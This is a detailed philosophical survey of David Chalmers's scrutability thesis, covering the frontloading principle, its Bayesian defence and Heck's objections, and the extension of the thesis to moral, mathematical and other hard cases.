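Chalmers argues that recognitional capacities that are reliable by luck must be rare, because a capacity with no suitable origin is much more likely to be unreliable than reliable. Suppose that 80 per cent of all recognitional capacities are reliable, and that there are at least four unreliable capacities for each one that is reliable by luck. Then 20 per cent are unreliable, so at most 20 / 4 = 5 per cent are reliable by luck. More generally, if a share r of capacities is reliable and there are at least k unreliable ones for each lucky one, the lucky share is at most (1 − r) / k.

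The result depends on numbers that nobody has measured. With r = 0.6 and k = 2, it would be 20 per cent. Heck also doubts that ungrounded capacities are rare, because some of our most basic mental resources, including our capacity for language, seem to develop without resting on evidence. Natural selection may explain why these are reliable, in which case they are not lucky in Chalmers's sense, but they are still ungrounded.

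Even one exception would refute a thesis about all knowable truths, so estimating that exceptions are rare does not fully defend it. But the truths that a lucky capacity detects can usually be known in other ways too. For example, anyone can find out whether a stranger is left-handed by watching him write. A counterexample would have to be a truth that only a lucky capacity could detect, and it is hard to think of an ordinary one.

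Even a real counterexample would be only a limited problem for the conditional version of scrutability. An expert who supposes PQI can use Q to imagine how a chick looks and apply her capacity to the imagined look. She does not need to know why the capacity works. Such a capacity is a bigger problem for the a priori version, which does not let her rely on anything she owes to experience.

### Where a sceptic can stop

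Both arguments depend on the judgment that PQI leaves out nothing relevant to an ordinary truth. In the argument from elimination, this means that PQI rules out every rival hypothesis, and in the argument from knowability, it means that no investigator ever needs another kind of evidence. Neither argument gives a general rule for inferring truths about lakes and trees from truths about shapes, materials and experiences. Both assume that someone who has the relevant concepts can make these inferences case by case.

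A sceptic who thinks that we might all be dreaming, and that nobody knows anything about lakes, will say that there are few knowable truths for the argument from knowability to start from. The same sceptic can accept the argument from elimination, because it concerns only what follows if PQI is true, and PQI is false in a world that is only a dream.

Elimination is still the better argument for those who are not sceptics about the external world. Heck calls it by far Chalmers's strongest argument for conditional scrutability. Heck also thinks the step from the Core Knowability Thesis to the scrutability of knowable truths is so short that anyone who doubted the conclusion would doubt the thesis equally. This seems right if the knowability argument is meant to persuade people who doubt scrutability. But the argument has some value for people who are undecided, because the thesis gives them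 cases to examine, such as the chicks. The knowability argument is also less demanding than elimination, since people can know things without being certain of them, and one far-fetched rival does not refute it.

A sceptic about elimination needs a rival hypothesis that fits PQTI, and the best candidate is caloric fluid. Unless T excludes it, the reasoner can reject it only on grounds of simplicity. In that case she may still be entitled to a high credence that temperature is molecular motion, but she has not eliminated the alternative. A sceptic can therefore accept that the truth about temperature is conditionally scrutable but deny that it is conclusively scrutable.

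She can also accept conditional scrutability and deny the a priori version. Chalmers himself limits the argument from knowability in this way, because he lets the subject use empirical background knowledge to reason from core evidence to M. For instance, Anna may already need to know that substances that look and behave alike in every test usually have the same composition.

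## From conditional to a priori scrutability: the frontloading principle

Even if the arguments from the Cosmoscope, elimination and knowability all succeed, some conditionals of the form "if PQTI, then M" may be knowable only to someone who has already learned a good deal about the world. Knowing them in this way would be enough for conditional scrutability but not for a priori scrutability.

Heck points out that conditional scrutability is therefore too weak for Chalmers's theory of meaning, on which a word's sense depends on the possibilities that a priori reasoning leaves open. Chalmers has two main arguments for the stronger, a priori thesis. He intends both to work for any truth M and any background knowledge, including Block and Stalnaker's assumption that the world is simple.

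### Suspending every empirical belief

Suppose Anna sets aside everything she has learned from perception, introspection and testimony. She no longer believes that there are lakes, that she went to school or that she has a body, but she still has the concept of water and can reason. She then supposes PQTI, which describes every lake, school and laboratory in the world. It seems that she could conclude, as before, that if PQTI is true, there is water in front of her. Since she had no empirical beliefs to rely on, she would know this conditional a priori.

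Chalmers calls this argument "somewhat flat-footed" and gives it less than two pages. As Heck explains, the argument is weak because we have to judge what an ideal reasoner could know in a state of doubt as complete as Descartes's, and we may leave an empirical belief in place without noticing. Chalmers admits that we are fallible about this.

People also disagree about which beliefs are empirical. Suppose Anna continues to assume that simple explanations are more likely to be true. A rationalist may hold that she is entitled to, because the assumption is a priori. An empiricist may answer that it is empirical, so she should have suspended it. We cannot settle this disagreement by imagining her state of doubt.

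### Moving the evidence into the conditional

Chalmers's main argument uses what he calls the frontloading principle:

If someone knows M with justification from E, then she can know "if E, then M" with justification independent of E.

Frontloading evidence means moving it from the background into the antecedent, the "if" part of a conditional. According to Chalmers, the evidence's role in justifying the conclusion "can be played just as well by supposing it as by believing it".

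A doctor, for example, may see a patient's rash and conclude that he has measles. If the rash supports her diagnosis, she could have known before she met him that if he had such a rash, he had measles. She would still have needed her medical training to know this, so the conditional is not yet a priori. To make it a priori, E has to include all the empirical evidence she relies on.

Donaldson illustrates this with a man called Aurel, who has never been to Australia. Aurel knows from testimony, maps and pictures that there is an opera house in Sydney. Call this truth M, and let E be an enormously long sentence that expresses all the empirical evidence he has ever had. The argument then runs as follows:

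1. Aurel knows M with justification from E.
2. By the frontloading principle, he can know "if E, then M" with justification independent of E.
3. Since E is all his empirical evidence, justification independent of E is independent of all his experience. So he can know "if E, then M" a priori.

This result is surprising because the maps and pictures could all be part of an elaborate practical joke, and nothing in the meaning of "opera house" rules this out. The conditional is therefore presumably synthetic, that is, not true by virtue of meaning alone. Many empiricists deny that anyone can know synthetic truths a priori. If the principle is right, they must either give up this view or deny that Aurel knows about the opera house. Chalmers accepts the result, and says he leans toward rationalism where Carnap leaned toward empiricism.

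The possibility of a joke also limits what Aurel can know. In *Varieties of Apriority* (2012), Chalmers compares conclusive a priori knowledge with weaker a priori support. Someone who checks many even numbers and infers that every even number above two is the sum of two primes may have good support for this belief, but has not ruled out an exception. Aurel can likewise be confident of his conditional but not certain of it, because frontloading moves his evidence into the antecedent without strengthening it.

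Suppose Anna knows "if PQTI, then M" only by relying on background knowledge E. By the frontloading principle, she can know "if PQTI and E, then M" without relying on E. If E includes all the empirical evidence she needs, this longer conditional is a priori. Chalmers then needs a separate argument to remove E from the antecedent.

### Supposing instead of believing

Chalmers defends the principle by describing four steps that someone could take. In Aurel's case they are:

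1. He suspends judgment about E.
2. He supposes that E is true.
3. Under this supposition, he concludes M, because E supports M.
4. He stops supposing E and keeps the conditional belief that if E is true, so is M.

Aurel did not believe E at any point in this reasoning, so his belief in E cannot be what justifies the conditional. Similarly, a mathematician can suppose that a number n is even, show that its square is then even, and conclude that if n is even, so is its square, without knowing whether n is even.

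Ram Neta and Laura Schroeter discussed the frontloading argument in separate commentaries in the journal *Analysis*. Neta's commentary, *Chalmers's Frontloading Argument for A Priori Scrutability* (2014), is entirely about the argument. Chalmers replied to both commentaries in *Front Loading and Fregean Sense* (2014). Heck grants the frontloading step for the sake of argument, but cites the two commentaries as examples of worries about it.

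Donaldson finds the four steps powerful but suggests two ways to resist them. A critic could argue that some methods of reasoning produce knowledge when we apply them to what we know but are not allowed under a supposition. In logic, for example, someone who has proved a theorem may infer that it is necessarily true, but someone who merely supposes that it is raining may not infer, on that supposition, that it is necessarily raining.

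To refute the principle, however, the critic needs an exception among the methods that lead from evidence to ordinary truths. Detectives and historians often apply these methods to evidence they do not yet have, as when a detective judges that if the fingerprints match, the butler was in the room. Learning something can also provide more evidence than supposing it, as in the Thebes rain example, but a defender can add the extra evidence to E. In that example, E would include the fact that the person learned about the rain.

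Donaldson also suggests that Aurel may be unable to suspend judgment about E, since E covers everything he has ever experienced. No actual person could. Chalmers can reply, as he does for very long proofs, that only the existence of a warrant matters. But the four steps are then less persuasive for Aurel than for the doctor, because we know what it is like to suspend judgment about a rash, whereas suspending judgment about all of one's evidence brings back the total doubt that made Chalmers's other argument weak. The frontloading argument is still better because ordinary cases like the doctor's can support it, but it requires accepting that what holds for small pieces of evidence also holds for all of it together.

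### The Bayesian defence

Chalmers also holds that something like the frontloading principle underlies conditionalization, the Bayesian rule for updating on new evidence. Someone who follows this rule when she learns E adopts her old credence in M given E as her new credence in M. She must therefore have had this conditional credence before she learned E, so learning E cannot have justified it.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 that Sydney has an opera house (M). She is about to look at a map of the city. Let E now be "the map shows an opera house". She thinks that E has a probability of 0.9 if there is an opera house and 0.001 if there is not. Then

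cr(M | E) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.001) ≈ 0.996.

When she sees an opera house on the map, her credence in M rises from 0.2 to 0.996. Her credence in M given E was already 0.996 before she looked, and it stays the same. She learned from the map that E is true, but she already had a view about how strongly E would support M.

The same reasoning applies to evidence that arrives in stages. Let cr₀ be her initial credences, cr₁ her credences after learning E₁, and cr₂ her credences after also learning E₂. Then

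cr₂(M) = cr₁(M | E₂) = cr₀(M & E₂ | E₁) / cr₀(E₂ | E₁) = cr₀(M | E₁ & E₂).

The same reasoning applies to all the evidence of a lifetime. If Aurel's confidence in the opera house is rational and he reached it by conditionalization, it equals his initial credence in M given all his evidence, and none of that evidence justified the initial credence. Real people do not begin life with a complete set of credences, but a defender can treat the initial credences as a record of how strongly each possible body of evidence would support each conclusion.

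### What the Bayesian defence leaves open

Bayesian rules put few limits on a person's starting credences. They require credences to obey the laws of probability and people to update by conditionalization. Someone can start with a credence of 0.01 in M given E, perhaps because he thinks that mapmakers mostly invent opera houses as a joke. He can then look at the map and become even more confident that there is no opera house, without breaking either rule.

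The Bayesian argument leaves a serious gap in the defence. It may show that learning E gives nobody a reason to change their credence in M given E, but it does not show that everyone should have had a high credence in M given E to begin with. If one rational person can accept a scrutability conditional while another denies it, it is hard to see how a priori reasoning alone could establish it.

Chalmers might appeal to convergence theorems. Under certain conditions, people who start with different credences come to agree as they gather more evidence. For instance, two people who disagree about whether a coin is fair will usually agree after enough tosses, as long as neither started with zero credence in the truth. They converge because a fair coin and a biased one produce different proportions of heads.

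They would not converge if the hypotheses predicted the same evidence. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂,

cr(H₁ | E) / cr(H₂ | E) = (cr(H₁) / cr(H₂)) × (cr(E | H₁) / cr(E | H₂)).

If both hypotheses make E equally likely, the last fraction is 1, and E does not change their relative credence. Someone who starts out thinking H₁ ten times as likely as H₂ will keep thinking so. The theorems therefore help with a scrutability conditional only if the base truths distinguish M from its rivals, which is essentially what a scrutability thesis claims. Bayesianism is compatible with a priori scrutability but provides no independent argument for it.

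Chalmers could require more of initial credences, for example that nobody may start by treating maps as jokes. This seems reasonable, but the argument would then depend mostly on this requirement, and an empiricist can ask how anyone knows a priori that it is correct.

Other theories reject conditionalization as the right rule. Donaldson mentions one of them, Brian Weatherson's "dynamic Keynesian model". Models of this general kind represent a person by a set of credence functions instead of one, because evidence often doesn't support an exact credence. In the dynamic version, new evidence can change which functions belong to the set, as well as the credences within each function.

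Suppose that, before she looks at the map, one of a person's credence functions gives M 0.5 given E, and another gives it 0.996. Seeing the opera house on the map rules out the first function, and she becomes confident of M. So on this model, learning E can justify a conclusion that merely supposing E beforehand does not.

A defender of frontloading will ask why the first function drops out. If the person could have known the reason in advance, she could have dropped the function while merely supposing E, and the principle would survive. The model threatens the principle only if experience can make a conclusion reasonable in a way that nobody could have worked out beforehand. It is not obvious that this ever happens, but the Bayesian defence does not rule it out, because it assumes conditionalization.

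### What suspending a belief may leave behind

Pickel (2016), in *Frontloading, Supposition, and Contraction*, objects to Chalmers's account of suspension. One of his examples is the claim that water covers most of the Earth, which we know from perceptual and introspective evidence. He argues that empirical information can contaminate the reasoning from this evidence to the claim, even after someone suspends belief in the evidence. If he is right, empiricists can use thought experiments freely without accepting substantive a priori truths.

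According to a well-known rule in the theory of belief change, people who give up a belief should lose so little that they would regain all their old beliefs by taking it back. Suppose Aurel gives up his belief in E and therefore also gives up M. For M to follow by logic alone when he adds E back, he must have kept the material conditional E ⊃ M. But he may have accepted this conditional only because he believed M, which he learned from experience. Still believing the conditional after giving up E therefore does not show that he is justified in believing it independently of E.

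A defender can reply that Aurel should also suspend E ⊃ M, and then reach it again by supposing E and reasoning to M. This deals with leftover beliefs, but experience may also leave habits behind. Aurel has learned to trust maps, and he may still trust them while supposing E, even if he has suspended every belief about their accuracy.

If the habit is reasonable because maps have usually been accurate, then Aurel's evidence for their accuracy is part of E. He can use that evidence under the supposition to justify his trust in maps, so the habit poses no problem. If the habit is neither supported by E nor reasonable a priori, one can doubt whether he knew about the opera house. This seems a good reply to the simplest form of the objection, but it assumes that whatever makes a habit reasonable is either a priori or something that a sentence in E can express.

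Rupert (2016), in *Embodied Knowledge, Conceptual Change, and the A Priori*, challenges that kind of assumption. He thinks physical interaction with the world, and the subconscious processing it involves, can change how people are disposed to apply their concepts. They may not be able to reach these new dispositions by reasoning, even from a complete description. For example, a potter who has handled clay for years may judge that a certain clay is ready to fire, although no description would have led her to this judgment as a beginner.

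Chalmers holds that if someone accepts "if E, then M" and then rejects M after learning only E, either she has reasoned badly or her concept has changed. On this view, the potter may now mean something different by "ready", or she may have gained evidence that the description left out. Rupert's objection is strongest where neither explanation fits. To answer it, Chalmers needs a way to tell when a concept has changed without assuming that it changes in every such case.

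### Conditionals about necessity

A different difficulty concerns conditionals that philosophers usually count as a priori. Saul Kripke argued that some necessary truths are empirical, such as that gold is a metal. On his view, we learn from chemistry that gold is a metal, and from philosophical reflection that if gold is a metal, it is necessarily a metal (assuming that gold exists).

But this conditional may rest on experience too. The word "jade" turned out to apply to two different minerals. If the things we call "gold" had been a mixture of many unrelated substances, it would be less clear that being a metal was essential to gold. So we may accept the conditional partly because we have learned that samples of gold have a common structure.

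The obvious response is to frontload this information, which gives "if gold is a metal, and all samples of gold have the same structure, then gold is necessarily a metal". A critic can then ask whether this longer conditional also depends on experience. The frontloading principle implies that if people know the conditional from some evidence, they can know a version with that evidence in the antecedent independently of it, but the principle does not specify the evidence. Knowing that such a version exists may be enough for a scrutability thesis, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to explain how people know what is necessary.

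### When experience justifies a belief

In the frontloading argument, E must include all the experience that helps justify a conclusion, but it need not include experience that only helped someone reach it. In *Varieties of Apriority*, Chalmers counts justification as independent of experience if experience plays no justifying role. For example, someone may need to see colours to acquire the concept of red, but this experience plays only an enabling role, because she does not need to check any red objects to know that red is red.

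Chalmers counts introspection as empirical because otherwise "I believe that I am Australian" could be a priori for him, and so scrutable from any base.

Timothy Williamson doubts that the distinction between experience's enabling and justifying roles is deep. Suppose someone knows that two marks nine inches apart would be at least nineteen centimetres apart. She does not know how to convert inches into centimetres, but imagines the marks and judges the distance by eye. She learned this skill from past experience, so that experience seems to do more than provide the concepts. But she does not use memories of particular measurements as evidence. Williamson concludes that it is not natural to classify her knowledge as either a priori or empirical.

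Chalmers answers that the relevant question is whether experience justifies the skill, which depends on how the person understands "centimetre". If she means whatever length people around her call a centimetre, her judgment rests on evidence about how they use the word. If she associates the word with a certain visible length, experience may have given her the concept without justifying the judgment. By contrast, her belief that the marks would be further apart than an ant's front and back legs clearly depends on what she has learned about the size of ants.

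In Anna's case, this means that nothing from her years among lakes needs to go into the antecedent if those years only helped her to acquire the concept of water. But if they also justify her expectation that the clear liquid in lakes is usually a single compound, the evidence for that expectation has to go in. These cases may often be hard to tell apart, because people learn what words mean and what the world is like at the same time.

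The rule does not help when a belief does not depend on the person's own experience. Pruss (2014), in *The a priori and the a posteriori*, imagines that we have evolved to believe both that the number one has a successor and that many snakes are dangerous. Both beliefs are true, and we have them because they helped our ancestors survive. It then seems that either both are a priori or both are empirical, although philosophers would usually classify them differently.

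Frontloading cannot distinguish the two beliefs, because neither depends on evidence that Anna could move into the antecedent. If she uses her innate belief about snakes to judge that an animal described in PQTI is dangerous, her justification is independent of her experience. A creature born with enough reliable beliefs of this kind could know most truths a priori, so most truths would be a priori scrutable from any base and the a priori thesis would be trivial.

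Chalmers considers several solutions to this problem. He could count innate information of this kind as basic empirical evidence and include it in E, even though it does not come from the person's own experience. He could instead define a priori justification as justification by reason alone, but he would then have to say what reason includes. His preferred notion, conclusive apriority, avoids the problem because no evolved instinct about snakes could justify certainty.

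The last solution limits what the frontloading argument can establish. Aurel's knowledge of the opera house is not certain, so frontloading his evidence gives only a nonconclusive conditional. To reach conclusive a priori scrutability, Chalmers has to start with conditionals that people can know with certainty given their background evidence. Ordinary knowledge cannot provide these, so he needs the argument from elimination, which claims that PQTI rules out every rival to M.

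## Whether the frontloaded evidence can be dropped again

Until Chalmers can remove the background evidence, E, from "if PQTI and E, then M", M is a priori scrutable only from a base larger than PQTI.

Adding a few truths of one kind would not be a problem, since the base would stay compact. But suppose M is "there is a kangaroo in the paddock", and E includes "animals that hop like that are kangaroos". In using the longer conditional, we then derive a truth about kangaroos partly from another truth about kangaroos. If deriving truths about water and trees required similar evidence, the base would have to contain most of the words that a compact base should leave out. Chalmers accepts that such open-ended evidence would be a problem for the a priori thesis.

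Heck calls this the level-crossing problem, because a scrutability thesis has to get from truths at one level to truths at a higher one. It is unrelated to the level-crossing principles about self-doubt. The problem is clearest for moral truths. A critic may hold that people given a full description of an eviction can judge that it was wrong only because they already know that making a family homeless for profit is wrong. Frontloading this knowledge gives "if PQTI, and it is wrong to make a family homeless for profit, then the eviction was wrong". The critic can accept that this conditional is a priori, because it derives one moral truth from another.

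### Replacing E with core evidence

Chalmers's answer uses the Core Knowability Thesis, that all knowable ordinary truths except Fitchian ones are knowable from core evidence. If Anna can know "if PQTI, then M" at all, she can know it from some core evidence, C, which concerns only her experiences and the primary and secondary qualities around her. He frontloads C instead of E, and then argues as follows, where "implies" means that the material conditional is a priori:

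1. PQTI and C together imply M.
2. PQTI implies C.
3. Therefore, PQTI implies M.

In Donaldson's summary of Chalmers's argument, the reason for the second premise is that a Cosmoscope user could obtain all of the evidence from the display. That is not quite enough, because if the user needed her school chemistry to get from the display to C, the conclusion would depend on school chemistry too. The second premise must therefore be a priori itself.

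Most core evidence is easy to drop after frontloading, since Q already describes the experiences and P the shapes and motions. But neither describes colours, sounds, tastes and smells. Heck points out that Chalmers cannot use frontloading to show that truths about these qualities follow a priori, because the frontloading argument is incomplete until he has shown this. He therefore needs a separate a priori argument for them. For most other hard cases, such as moral and social truths, Chalmers argues only for conditional scrutability and relies on the frontloading argument to get from there to a priori scrutability.

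Chalmers thinks it plausible that truths about secondary qualities follow from PQI. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *physicalism and objective colour* describes a view of colour that suggests how they could. On this view, a shirt is red if it is disposed to give a normal observer a reddish experience under normal conditions. P describes the shirt and the light, and the laws and counterfactuals in Q settle which experiences the shirt would cause. If anyone who understands "red" can work out that red things are those that look red in normal conditions, the shirt's colour follows a priori.

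Byrne and Hilbert, in *Are Colors Secondary Qualities?*, argue that such views owe much of their appeal to a mistaken picture of perception. But the scrutability of colour does not depend on them. If redness is a physical property of surfaces, such as a way of reflecting light, P describes that property, and a reasoner can use Q to find out which surfaces usually look red to people. Scrutability is harder to defend if colours are simple properties over and above both physics and experience. Chalmers would then have to add truths about secondary qualities to the base, which he is willing to do.

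### What Core Knowability has to claim

Heck's main criticism concerns the first premise. Frontloading C makes the conditional a priori only if Anna relied on nothing empirical besides C, and Chalmers does say that C "was the total relevant empirical evidence". Heck asks whether the Core Knowability Thesis entitles him to say so, and distinguishes two readings of it:

- On the lenient reading, people can get from core evidence to every knowable truth, but they may need background knowledge, or ways of inferring that work only in a world like ours.
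- On the strict reading, they can get there without any such help.

The lenient reading is enough when Chalmers first uses the thesis, to argue for conditional scrutability, but the frontloading argument requires the strict one. Let E be "water is H2O", which Anna learned at school. Chemists can know E from core evidence C about how flasks look and where needles point on dials, but perhaps only by assuming that the world is simple. In that case "if C, then E" is not a priori, and replacing E with C does not remove the empirical assumption.

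The thesis also has to cover more than ordinary truths. Chalmers also uses the frontloading argument for moral and social truths, and the background knowledge E could be of any kind. Even the conditional "if PQTI, then M" is hardly an ordinary truth, since its antecedent is in the language of a completed physics. Heck doubts that the case for Core Knowability extends to such conditionals, because that case seems to rest on how creatures like us acquire knowledge, and only a reasoner with far greater powers could know these conditionals.

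### Why the strict reading makes frontloading redundant

Heck then argues that the strict reading makes frontloading unnecessary. Chalmers's argument from knowability already goes from core evidence to conditionals that begin with the base. On the strict reading, its starting point involves no empirical help, and Heck finds no later step that needs any. The last step requires the base to imply the truths about experiences and qualities a priori, but Chalmers already needs this to remove C. So PQTI implies every knowable truth without any frontloaded evidence.

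Chalmers can extend the result to unknowable truths using the reasons he gave for the conditional version, which he notes apply equally to the a priori one. The best-known dispute doesn't depend on this extension, because it is about whether "water is H2O" follows a priori, and people already know that water is H2O.

One step in the argument from knowability turns an inference into a conditional. Heck concludes that this is not frontloading, despite having been tempted to think it was, because the step is ordinary conditional proof and moves no background knowledge into the antecedent. Even without this step, the argument would show that anyone who learned PQTI could infer every knowable truth without further empirical evidence, and Heck thinks this might be enough for most of Chalmers's purposes.

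This does not show that the a priori thesis is false, because a redundant argument can still be sound. But people who doubt the thesis have at least as much reason to doubt the strict reading. PQTI specifies the molecular make-up of everything in the world, whereas core evidence includes nothing about molecules. So according to the strict reading, someone could work out a priori what water is made of from how laboratories look, sound and smell.

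A rationalist who thinks that the principles of good scientific inference are a priori may accept even this, at least if the conclusion need not be certain. But Block and Stalnaker objected that one such principle, the preference for simplicity, is empirical. Chalmers meant the frontloading argument to answer all such objections at once, and it cannot if it depends on a premise that these critics would reject.

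### Inference habits learned from experience

The strict reading adds something even though the core evidence that grounds a piece of knowledge is supposed to include all the empirical evidence for it, because experience can also shape how someone reasons from that evidence. Someone who has often seen smoke and fire together may infer fire from smoke without ever having formed the belief that they occur together. Chalmers discusses this as the objection from empirical inference.

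Some habits of this kind may not come from the person's own experience. Heck cites work by Susan Gelman and others as strong evidence that children favour natural kinds, which are groups of things with a shared underlying nature, so early that the preference may be innate. A child who expects two similar lumps of metal to be alike inside has not collected evidence that the world is full of natural kinds, but the expectation leads to knowledge because the world happens to be full of them.

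This allows a better version of Block and Stalnaker's objection. Perhaps we can know that water is H2O because the world is in fact simple and our habits of inference suit it, whether or not we know that it is simple. Someone who suspended all her empirical beliefs would still have these habits, and there would be no belief about simplicity to frontload.

Chalmers replies that for every empirical inference there is a closely related one that uses a justified belief instead of a habit of inference. Suppose Anna infers that a liquid has the same composition as water because it behaves like water in every test. Let S be "things that behave alike in every test usually have the same composition". Someone who knew S could use it as a premise and reach the same conclusion without Anna's habit. Chalmers can then frontload S.

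But S is about composition, so it is not core evidence, and the level-crossing problem returns. To remove S, Chalmers says to reapply the original arguments for the a priori thesis. The main one is the frontloading argument, which needs the strict reading of Core Knowability. That reading assumes that people can do without empirical inferences. As Heck concludes, the reply is circular.

That seems right about the reply as a general strategy, but individual assumptions may still be removable. PQTI describes the behaviour and composition of every sample there is, so an ideal reasoner could check S by comparing the samples and would not have to assume it. The assumption deRosset needed in order to exclude caloric fluid is harder to remove, because it concerns the simplicity of particular causal links, and PQTI may not settle what those links are.

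### Frontloading again and again

Perhaps Chalmers could make do with the lenient reading by repeating the manoeuvre. Heck examines this idea without attributing it to him. Suppose Anna knows "if PQTI, then M" with the help of E₀. On the lenient reading, she can know E₀ from core evidence C₀, but perhaps only with the help of E₁. She can know E₁ from C₁, perhaps with the help of E₂, and so on. Frontloading the help at each stage gives a series of a priori conditionals:

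- If C₀ and E₁, then E₀.
- If C₁ and E₂, then E₁.
- If C₂ and E₃, then E₂.

All the core evidence taken together does not imply E₀, so it does not let us drop every E. Suppose that every C is true and every E is false. Each conditional in the series then has a false antecedent, which makes it true as a material conditional. The core evidence and the conditionals can therefore all be true even if E₀ is false.

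If the series ended with some E that followed from core evidence alone, Anna could work back from it to E₀, but the lenient reading does not guarantee that the series ends. Even if she has only a finite amount of background knowledge, the series could loop. For example, let E₀ be "everything Bob says is true" and E₁ be "everything Carol says is true". Anna has heard Carol say that everything Bob says is true (C₀), and has heard Bob say the same of Carol (C₁). If she already trusts one of them, she can infer that the other is truthful too, but the two remarks alone don't rule out that both are liars.

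Anna could check some of what Bob says for herself, but the logic of the example would be the same if E₀ and E₁ were assumptions about the simplicity of the world that nobody could check in this way. The loop also doesn't mean that anyone actually reasons in a circle. The lenient reading concerns only how people could come to know E₀ and E₁, and they may in fact know them in other ways.

Applying the thesis just once, to the conjunction of all truths that are not core evidence, does not entitle Anna to leave the further truths she needs out of her premises, even though they are then part of what she is trying to derive. Heck imagines someone who thinks that experience can give us knowledge of an external world, but only through inferences that depend on there being one. Frontloading then gives "if we have this evidence and there is an external world, then there is an external world", which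 is a priori but useless for deriving an external world from the evidence alone.

### PQTI or a larger base

Chalmers published his reply to Neta, Schroeter and Stanley in 2014, four years before Heck's paper, so it does not address these objections. He commented on Heck's drafts and confirmed privately that he meant the argument to reach PQTI itself, not only PQTI together with E. Heck's later chapter, *Chalmers on Analyticity and A Priority*, still refers readers to the 2018 paper for the case against Chalmers's arguments.

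Heck's objections do not affect conditional scrutability, and Heck grants the frontloading principle. Together, these two claims still imply that every truth is a priori scrutable from PQTI plus whatever empirical help the reasoner needs. If a few general principles about simplicity and natural kinds are enough, the base is only slightly larger than PQTI. If moral truths need moral help, the base also needs one more family of terms, the moral vocabulary. The base would stop being compact only if very many subjects each needed help in their own terms. Truths about kangaroos seem unlikely to need such help, since PQTI covers every animal's anatomy and ancestry and how people use the word "kangaroo".

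A somewhat larger base would still serve several of Chalmers's purposes. He notes that his main applications to meaning do not depend on the more specific scrutability theses, though they work better if the base contains only basic indexicals and context-independent expressions. He holds that his account of how words change their meaning needs even less, only conditional scrutability.

Heck suggests defending a priori scrutability from PQTI itself one case at a time, by arguing that the particular assumptions behind each conditional are harmless. The argument from elimination already works in roughly this way, and it is more convincing for lakes and lumps of gold than for temperature.

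## From ordinary truths to all truths and all scenarios

The arguments so far concern ordinary truths about the actual world. They do not cover other truths, such as those about numbers and duties, or other ways the world might turn out to be. Chalmers extends the thesis to cover both.

### The hard cases

Chalmers takes the truths he set aside one subject at a time, covering fifteen subjects from mathematics to counterfactuals, and has no single argument for all of them. When a truth seems not to be scrutable from the base, he can deny that the sentence is determinately true or false, give the ideal reasoner greater powers, or add to the base.

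All three responses are possible for the continuum hypothesis, the claim that any infinite collection of real numbers can be paired off one to one with either the whole numbers or all the real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, neither prove nor refute it. The notion of a set may be too imprecise for the hypothesis to be true or false. Or an ideal reasoner might be able to settle the question by seeing that some further axiom is true. If the hypothesis is true but no reasoning could establish it, Chalmers can add it to the base. The base would stay compact because P already uses mathematical vocabulary.

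Many mathematical truths are hard to know only because human reasoning is limited. For example, Chalmers says that an ordinary Cosmoscope user could not settle the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. An ideal reasoner could settle it by reasoning alone, without the device.

Names usually require no addition. Suppose a reasoner wants to know whether Homer was blind, but knows only that people credit him with the *Iliad*. She can use P to trace the name back through speakers and manuscripts. If the trail ends with one poet, she can check whether he was blind. He would be Homer even if someone else had composed the *Iliad*. Saul Kripke argued for this view of names by reflecting on imagined cases, and scrutability requires the same kind of judgment.

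People use a word deferentially when what it refers to depends on how others in their community use it. Hilary Putnam could not tell elms from beeches, but his word "elm" still referred only to elms, because he relied on people who could. A reasoner can find out whether there is an elm in his garden by identifying these experts and working out which trees they call elms. If each expert deferred to another, the word would arguably refer to nothing, and there would be no truth about elms for the reasoner to miss.

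Vague words are more troublesome. Suppose a man has a few thousand thin hairs. PQTI specifies every hair, but may not settle whether he is bald. This is a problem only on Timothy Williamson's view that vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. "He is bald" could then be an unscrutable truth. Adding it to the base is a poor solution, because "tall", "heap" and most other ordinary words would need similar additions, and the base would soon stop being compact. Chalmers would need a general principle that fixes each word's boundary from how people use it, or he would have to reject Williamson's theory.

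T. Parent's *An Objection to the Laplacean Chalmers* (2016) argues that quantum indeterminacy still threatens the thesis, and that Chalmers could avoid the problem by putting more into the base but does not put in enough. The base seems sufficient for actual events, since P includes the time at which each atom decays. Counterfactuals are harder. If nobody ran an experiment in which a detector would have had an even chance of clicking, the laws and the actual history do not settle whether it would have clicked. Chalmers can either deny that there is a truth about this or include that truth among the counterfactuals in P.

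### Moral truths and the order of derivation

Chalmers does not commit himself to a theory of ethics. *Getting Moral Truths from Non-Moral Truths* (2010) quotes a draft in which he considers ideal reasoners who agree on every nonmoral truth but still disagree about morality. He thinks it natural to conclude that neither side is right, so there is no moral truth that they fail to know. He rejects the view that some moral truths are unknowable even to such reasoners, because our apparent moral knowledge is the best reason to believe in moral truths at all.

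Hunt doubts that any single reasoner could know every moral truth if people learn such truths through their emotions. Nobody can feel malicious and compassionate at the same time, and feeling these emotions in turn may not help, because some experiences permanently change a person's character. Hunt allows that a community might collectively know all the moral truths. A defender can add that the thesis requires only that each truth be scrutable, not that one person know them all. But the conjunction of two moral truths is also a truth, and if nobody could grasp both, nobody could work out the conjunction.

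Hunt also objects that Chalmers argues for the scrutability of moral truths from all nonmoral truths, which include much more than PQTI. Chalmers does the same in some other cases, as when he derives deferential truths from nondeferential ones. This is not a problem if the chain of derivations ends in PQTI. For example, truths about Putnam's elms depend on truths about what experts mean, and these may depend on truths about behaviour and experience. But suppose that what people believe depends partly on what they ought to believe, and what they ought to do depends partly on what they believe. Deriving truths about belief and normative truths from each other would not show that either follow from PQTI. Chalmers therefore needs to show that the derivations end in PQTI, or add to the base wherever they go in a circle.

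### Every way the world might be

Generalized scrutability extends the thesis from the actual world to every scenario. A sentence is epistemically possible if its negation is not a priori. "There are ghosts" is epistemically possible, even if it is false. Chalmers defines generalized scrutability as the thesis that there is one compact class of sentences, C, such that every epistemically possible sentence is scrutable from some epistemically possible part of C. The sentences in that part need not be true, but they cannot be ruled out together a priori.

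As Donaldson notes, this does not follow from the thesis about PQTI, because a vocabulary that suffices for our world may not suffice for all the others. Even a type-A materialist, who thinks a description of our world needs no separate truths about experience, may need words for nonphysical minds to describe a world that has them. Another example is what Chalmers calls Edenic redness, a simple property that objects seem to have when we look at them. Perhaps no object in our world has it, but objects in the Garden of Eden might. The vocabulary for all scenarios must then include a word for it.

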